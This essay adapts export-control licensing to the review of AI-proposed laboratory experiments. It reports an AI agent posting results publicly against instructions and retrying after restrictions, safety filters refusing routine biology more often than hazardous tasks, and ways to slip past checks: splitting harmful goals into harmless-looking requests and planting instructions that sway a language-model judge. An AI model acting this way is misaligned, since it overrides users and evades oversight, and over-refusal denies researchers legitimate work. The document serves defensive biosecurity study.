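Suppose a customer uses 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. Each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and runs at 40% of capacity, so the total is about 1.04 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If the government limited each customer to 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, the cloud company would report a breach. But if the customer divided the work equally between two cloud companies, each would report about 5.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which is below the limit.

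Avellar and Grunewald recognise this problem and suggest that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Adding up two companies' reports is easy if the customer used the same identity with both. Combining DNA orders is harder, because someone must work out whether the pieces fit together and what they would make.

A model for forecasting the weather and a model for designing weapons could use the same amount of computing, so the total still does not show what the computing is for. Avellar and Grunewald point out that some of the most dangerous uses may not need an exceptional amount. They therefore treat end-use verification as one layer of enforcement, not as the main protection against a determined adversary.

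### What the two reviewers can observe

The sequence in a DNA order can indicate a hazard before anyone has made the molecule, whereas an AI chip is the same whether it will train a translation model or a weapons model. A chip seller must therefore rely more than a DNA supplier on information about the customer.

| | Gene synthesis | AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| Visible before supply | The sequence, the customer's identity, earlier orders from the same supplier | The number of chips, the customer's ownership and business, the data centre's facilities |
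| Visible afterwards | Usually little, although a benchtop synthesiser can check each new job | The chips' location if someone verifies it, and the amount of computing if a cloud company hosts the work |
| Taken largely on trust | The planned experiment and who will handle the DNA | The model's purpose and who will benefit from it |

The DNA supplier learns more from its product than a chip seller does only when its screening software recognises a hazard in the sequence. A 2010 National Academies study concluded that nobody could yet predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. Mehta and Hopkins expect AI tools to make it easier to design sequences that avoid list-based screening.

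After delivery, end use may be easier to check in computing than in gene synthesis. A cloud company hosts the customer's work and can measure its scale, while a DNA company usually ships the product and sees nothing more of it. Looking more closely at the computing work would intrude on the customer's business, and Avellar and Grunewald consider even the simple audit of operations "relatively invasive".

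In both fields, the reviewer must judge work the customer hasn't done yet. A university can confirm that a researcher has a vaccine project, and an auditor can confirm that a company develops software, but neither can confirm what the experiment or the trained model will lead to. The customer may not know either, because an honest researcher might change the plan after an unexpected result, just as GPT-5's list of reagents grew after its first rounds.

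For AI chips, a change of end use can require a new licence even if the owner stays the same. HHS's 2023 guidance on DNA, by contrast, asks laboratories to record transfers of dangerous sequences, so a researcher who keeps the DNA but uses it in a different experiment has no transfer to record.

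## Reviewing AI-proposed experiments by the purpose of the whole sequence

A laboratory that already has its DNA, reagents and instruments can change the purpose of its work without ordering anything. Its suppliers' checks will miss the change, so someone has to review the experiments. Export licensing officers have long had to judge what a set of ordinary goods would be used for together, and most of their methods have a rough equivalent in the laboratory.

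### What each part of the export system becomes

The control list is the easiest part of export control to adapt for reviewing AI-proposed experiments. Gene synthesis companies already compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences, and a laboratory can keep a similar hazard list that also covers organisms, toxins and materials.

The end user becomes whoever commissions the work, including any organisation behind the customer, not the AI system that wrote the proposal. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* reports a proposal that cloud laboratories verify who their customers are and form a security consortium modelled on the gene synthesis industry's. Avellar and Grunewald see similar checks on chip buyers as a way to screen customers before a sale, but not to monitor them afterwards. A cloud laboratory would face the same limit, because a customer who passes the check may later propose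 something quite different.

End use is harder to apply to experiments, because an experiment mostly produces knowledge, which has no single use. The nearest equivalent is what the combined results of the sequence would enable someone to do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) raises a similar question about software agents. It describes a model that could work alone for long periods and sometimes took steps its users did not want. OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking single actions was not enough, and that safety also requires asking "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

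Researchers have built or proposed several of the other parts. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that judges each step an AI research agent proposes in light of the agent's earlier steps. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes software that reviews a plan for editing a human genome before anyone orders the DNA. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards, recommends that related DNA orders be screened together and that suppliers keep secure records of what they make. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes that AI developers register research plans in advance and keep records for inspectors, as part of a possible international agreement to halt some AI research.

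In the table, "inference" marks a translation that comes from export practice and not from a published proposal.

| Export control | Experiment review | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Control list | Hazard list of sequences, organisms and materials | Published, and in use for DNA orders |
| End user | Whoever commissions the work | Published: *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* |
| End use | What the combined results would enable | Partly published: Swaminathan and colleagues and OpenAI judge whole sequences of actions |
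| Rule on whole plants | Review of the complete plan before the first step | Published for genome editing: Mahaboob Ali and colleagues |
| Procurement pattern analysis | Linking related requests over time | Published for DNA orders: *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* |
| Post-shipment check | Comparing what the laboratory ran with what the reviewer approved | Inference; Scher proposes similar records for AI research |
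| Knowledge standard | How much suspicion obliges a laboratory or AI provider to stop and ask | Inference |
| Informed notice | An authority's warning that a certain customer or line of work now needs review | Inference |
| Sharing of denials | Laboratories telling one another about refusals | Inference, although the proposed consortium could organise it |

Informed notice may be the most useful of the inferred parts. If an intelligence agency learned that an institute worked for a weapons program, an official could tell cloud laboratories that any experiment for that institute now needs approval. As in export control, the laboratories could then act on information they would never have found on their own, without seeing the evidence. Under the new American DNA rules, suppliers mainly send information to the authorities instead.

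### A review, step by step

The procedure below adapts a licensing officer's questions to an experiment sequence. It too is an inference from export practice, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. The person who commissions the work states the aim and what result would count as success. If an AI system chose the aim, a person still has to adopt it and answer for it.
2. The reviewer asks which experiments that aim needs, preferably before reading the proposal. Otherwise the proposed steps may seem more necessary than they are.
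3. The reviewer compares this answer with the proposal and looks for steps that the aim does not explain. Missing steps matter too, because a project that never tests whether it has reached its stated aim may have another one.
4. The reviewer judges the combined result. If every experiment worked, what could someone do with the results and materials that they could not do before?
5. The reviewer asks about anything that remains unexplained, and checks the answer with someone other than the customer.
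6. The reviewer approves the sequence, approves it with conditions or refuses it, and records the reasons.

At the last step, a reviewer has more choices than a licensing officer usually does. The Australia Group's guidelines let governments attach extra conditions to a transfer, but officials have to rely on a distant buyer to follow them. A laboratory that runs the experiments can enforce its own conditions, such as substituting a safer organism, keeping certain materials in the building, or pausing after the third experiment until the reviewer has seen the results. In one of Swaminathan and colleagues' biology tests, three requests had each passed an individual check, but the software blocked the third and redirected the AI agent to a harmless organism.

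Software that does part of this review may work better if it ignores the stated aim. BioFirewall removes all free text from a plan and applies fixed rules to the rest, such as where an edit would go in the genome and whether a child could inherit it. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues chose this design because text can manipulate a language model used as a judge. In their tests, hostile instructions accompanying a plan made each of two openly available language models reverse a blocking verdict in 8 of 12 trials, but failed in all 22 attempts on a more advanced model. Fixed rules avoid this problem but still depend on someone describing the plan correctly.

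A licensing officer needs to know the stated aim in order to check it, because it may turn out to be false, as the textile-mill story did. A laboratory could therefore have software check the plan for hazards without seeing the aim, and then have a person decide whether the aim is believable and explains the steps.

Step 4 of the review is itself risky because it requires someone to work out what a dangerous combination would achieve, and a detailed record of that reasoning could help a malicious reader. The laboratory could circulate the decision and restrict access to the reasoning. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) similarly published two sample tasks from its biosecurity test and restricted access to the full set.

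### Six steps labelled A to F

Suppose an AI system proposes six experiments, A to F, and the customer states a harmless aim. A specialist tells the reviewer that there are several ways to reach this aim and that all six experiments are reasonable choices, but that each is twice as likely to appear in a project with a certain hazardous aim. For example, experiment A might appear in 60% of projects with the hazardous aim and 30% of projects with the stated aim.

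If one project in 10,000 has the hazardous aim, the odds start at 1 to 9,999. As with flags on purchase enquiries, each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds. If six steps each double the odds, the odds become 64 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.6%.

For each hazardous project with these six steps, there would be about 156 honest ones. Refusing them all would do a lot of damage to honest research, but asking each customer why they chose these steps might take only an hour, so the evidence supports asking rather than refusing.

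The answer changes a good deal if the reviewer learns something else:

| What the reviewer knows | Odds of the hazardous aim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the steps | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| Six steps, each twice as likely under the hazardous aim, and independent | 64 to 9,999 | 0.6% |
| The same six steps, which laboratories always perform together | 2 to 9,999 | 0.02% |
| Five such independent steps, and a step F that is fifty times as likely | 1,600 to 9,999 | 14% |
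| The same, and a false explanation of F that is twenty times as likely | 32,000 to 9,999 | 76% |

Steps, like flags, are rarely independent. If A to F are a standard workflow, a reviewer who sees A should already expect the rest, so the six steps count as one piece of evidence. A reviewer who doubled the odds for each step would multiply them by 64 instead of 2, overstating them by a factor of 32.

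The fourth row describes a step, F, with no obvious role in the stated aim. The probability that the customer is dishonest is only 14%, so the reviewer should ask for an explanation before refusing. If an outside specialist confirms that F is a routine control for that kind of instrument, F no longer counts against the customer and the probability falls to about 0.3%. If the explanation proves false, the probability rises to 76%. One unexplained step and one false answer can therefore be much stronger evidence of dishonesty than six slightly unusual steps.

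These numbers are invented and concern only the customer's aim, so the reviewer still has to judge the result. The reviewer should stop or change the sequence if A to F together would produce something as dangerous as a listed pathogen, even if the customer is certainly honest, because an honest laboratory can be robbed or publish too much. If the result would be harmless in anyone's hands, even a 14% chance of a bad motive might justify only a closer look at the customer.

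### Tests of step-by-step and sequence-level review

Someone can get past a filter that checks each request separately by splitting a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests. Current safeguards also make many mistakes on single requests. Wintermute and colleagues gave AI agents 61 routine biology tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard, usually in attached data. They tested 16 combinations of model and surrounding software. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused routine work more often than hazardous work.

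The two refusal rates were strongly correlated across the systems (0.91). This suggests that most refusals were reactions to worrying words, which were more common in the routine tasks. With GPT-5.5, an automatic filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined 4%.

If such a filter blocked 40% of routine tasks at random, an honest project of six tasks would have less than a 5% chance of avoiding every block. The blocks would probably cluster in fields such as virology and toxicology, so many projects would avoid them and a few would become almost impossible. Checking each step with the same filter therefore burdens honest research more as projects get longer. The filter may still miss harmful use, which Wintermute and colleagues expect to involve many exchanges with an AI system, alternating with laboratory results.

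*SafeScientist* (2025) describes an earlier system that protects several stages of AI-run research. It combines a filter on requests, oversight of the AI agents, a check on their use of tools and an ethical review of the finished paper. Swaminathan and colleagues point out that these layers don't share their findings, so a warning about a research idea does not reach the software that checks the experiment.

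SciTrace adds a record of risk that all the stages share, with five levels from safe to block. Any stage or tool call can raise the level, and certain pairs of risks raise it further. The software then allows, modifies or blocks a tool call.

Swaminathan and colleagues tested SciTrace on 240 high-risk research tasks and 120 tasks involving risky use of scientific tools. They identified 80 cases in which the older system had approved every tool call but GPT-4o, acting as judge, considered the whole sequence unsafe. SciTrace caught 63 of them, or 78.8%. It caught about 83% in biology and medicine but only 64% in information science, where the dangerous sequences tended to involve private data instead of physical materials.

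This is fairly direct evidence that software can find hazards by looking at a sequence of research steps. But the benchmark consists of risky tasks, so the 78.8% figure doesn't show how often the software would wrongly flag ordinary research. The judge also matched human ratings imperfectly. In an informal check on 60 tasks, its scores correlated with them at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry, and 0.62 in materials science and physics. The same model both proposed and reviewed the experiments, so it could overlook a hazard in both roles. A laboratory would do better to use a different reviewer. The extra checks lengthened each run by 37% to 44%, which would hardly matter if the experiments themselves took days.

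*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measured false alarms, though on general computer tasks. Its test of split requests used 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences, in which an AI agent carried out each request in turn. The paper compared monitors, AI models that read the agent's work and score how suspicious it is, and let each flag up to 10% of the harmless sequences.

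A monitor given only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful sequences, while one given the whole conversation so far caught 96%. The gap was smaller when measured by the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful sequence higher than a random harmless one, which was 0.90 for the first monitor and 0.96 for the second.

With a 10% false-alarm rate and one hazardous sequence in 10,000, the monitor would flag about 1,000 honest sequences for each hazardous one it caught. Its flags, like those on purchase enquiries, could help a reviewer decide what to read first but could not justify a refusal.

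The monitors' timing was worse than their overall accuracy. Pramod and colleagues marked the period from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the harmful goal. Monitors that judged the agent's actions raised their first flag within this period in only 33% to 50% of the harmful sequences, and most of their other flags came too early. An early flag is less of a problem in a laboratory than in software, because a reviewer can respond with a question while harmless preparation continues. A flag raised after the last experiment is much less useful.

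Early flags have less evidence behind them, however. Most of the models that Pramod and colleagues tried as monitors also flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused at the point where it would first have done something harmful. A similar monitor in a laboratory might flag an AI system for mentioning a dangerous route in order to reject it. Monitors could also perform worse in practice, because a single AI model wrote all the agent's messages and the main tests did not include an opponent who was adapting to the monitors.

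The evidence on reviewing complete plans is thinner. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues divided hazardous genome-editing plans into parts that each passed review, and their software linked the parts in all 120 cases. They designed these cases to exercise the two linking methods they had built, so they describe the result as a check that the methods work, not a measure of robustness. The software also refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but all of these came from three templates. The statistical upper limit on the refusal rate is about 1% if the plans are treated as independent, and 63% if each template is treated as one independent case. The test therefore provides very little evidence about how often the software would obstruct a working laboratory.

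OpenAI has used sequence-level monitoring on its own staff's work. After adding the monitor, it replayed a small set of tasks in which the long-running model had taken unwanted actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. OpenAI gives no detection rates, so the replay mainly shows that such a monitor is practical enough to use.

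### Where the laboratory differs from a licensing office

Catch-all clauses lean heavily on government intelligence. A laboratory reviewer has none, and may know only the protocol and the customer's name.

The company that provides the AI system may be better informed. Its records could include the customer's earlier requests, the plans the system considered and dropped, and the results from each round. But these records do not establish who the customer is, and they are incomplete if the customer uses several AI providers or runs an open model privately. Scher similarly argues that, because running a model takes relatively few chips, inspectors would have to monitor nearly all the relevant chips to be confident of detecting forbidden AI research. Providers are therefore more likely to use their records to find a careless customer or an unintended hazard than a well-prepared weapons program.

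Researchers may also object to an AI company reading their unpublished ideas. Scher suggests software that screens research and reports only possible violations to human inspectors, which would keep most of the content private. The inspectors would still need a way to confirm that the software had examined the right material and that nobody had tricked it.

Exploratory research is harder to review by purpose because it often has no fixed end use. A buyer of pumps should know what they are for, but a scientist may run an experiment to find out what to do next. Scher, who favours registering research plans in advance, concedes that predicting the downstream effects of research is inherently difficult.

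A reviewer could approve a range of work instead of a fixed list of experiments. The approval would name the permitted materials, organisms, scale and kinds of result, and any step outside that range would need a new review. Under such an approval, GPT-5's protein project would have needed another review to buy extra reagents, but not to test thousands of new mixtures of approved ones. BioFirewall is stricter, because its signed approval covers one exact plan and becomes invalid if anyone changes that plan. This suits a fully designed genome edit, but it would repeatedly halt a project that redesigns its experiments after each round.

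One weakness of approving a range is that a new combination of approved materials could be hazardous. The reviewer would need to check the accumulated results from time to time, even if no step had left the range. This would add to a workload that may already be growing. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* predicts that ethics boards will receive many more proposals written by AI. But a written range lets the reviewer establish that a laboratory went outside it without having to prove a bad motive. Scher similarly expects registration mainly to prevent accidental violations and make deliberate ones harder to excuse.

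Results are also harder to control than goods. An inspector can check after delivery whether a machine is in the stated place, but nobody can take back a result that other people have read. OpenAI gives a harmless example. A user told the long-running model to post its results only to an internal channel, but the model also submitted them to a public website. The results included a more efficient way to train a small language model. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other people had already seen the method and later used it in their own entries.

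A laboratory cannot rely on checks after the work as heavily as American export officials do. *SafeScientist* reports that its ethical review raised the ethics scores of AI-written papers by 44.4% on average, but improving a paper does not undo the experiment it describes. The reviewer should judge the combined result of the sequence before the laboratory runs the experiment that would complete it. If the danger depends on how that experiment turns out, the laboratory could withhold the result from both the customer and the AI system until the reviewer has seen it. Withholding results would slow the work, so it makes sense only at the few points where a dangerous result is plausible.

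A customer refused by one laboratory can go to another. It would help if laboratories told each other about refusals, but export control's no-undercut rule would be a poor model because it does not cover catch-all refusals, which are the closest equivalent to refusing a sequence of unlisted experiments.

Sharing refusals could also harm honest researchers, because one reviewer's mistake might shut a customer out of every laboratory in the group. A laboratory notified of another's refusal should therefore treat it as a reason to ask questions, and the notice should expire unless someone renews it. A customer with a private laboratory could still ignore the arrangement.

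The refused party may also be an AI system, which can rewrite a proposal within minutes. OpenAI found that its earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, while the long-running model often kept trying. A laboratory that reviewed each new version separately would give such a system many chances to find one that passes. The reviewer needs to see earlier refusals alongside the revised proposal and check whether the revision changes the combined result or only the steps.

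A test based on intent will also miss a hazardous sequence that an AI system has assembled by accident. Unintended consequences account for a quarter of the tasks in the benchmark that Swaminathan and colleagues used, although that does not indicate how common they are in real research. The calculation for steps A to F would also miss such a sequence, because it estimates only the chance of a hazardous aim.

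The reviewer can still judge the combined result, but this is the hardest step of the review. In this case an honest aim could account for every experiment, so there may be no unexplained one to draw attention to the danger. The reviewer has to recognise the hazard from the results alone, which requires knowing the field well. Even a specialist may miss a hazard that nobody has seen before.

An honest customer does not want the hazard either, and will often accept another way to reach the same goal. In Swaminathan and colleagues' tests, SciTrace raised the share of tasks refused outright by 5.9 percentage points over the older system, and the share redirected to a safe alternative by 12.2 points. OpenAI's monitor pauses the work and lets the user decide whether to continue, which is reasonable if the main harm from a mistake would be the loss of some of the user's files. But a dangerous biological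 result could harm people far from the laboratory, so someone other than the customer should decide whether the experiments resume.
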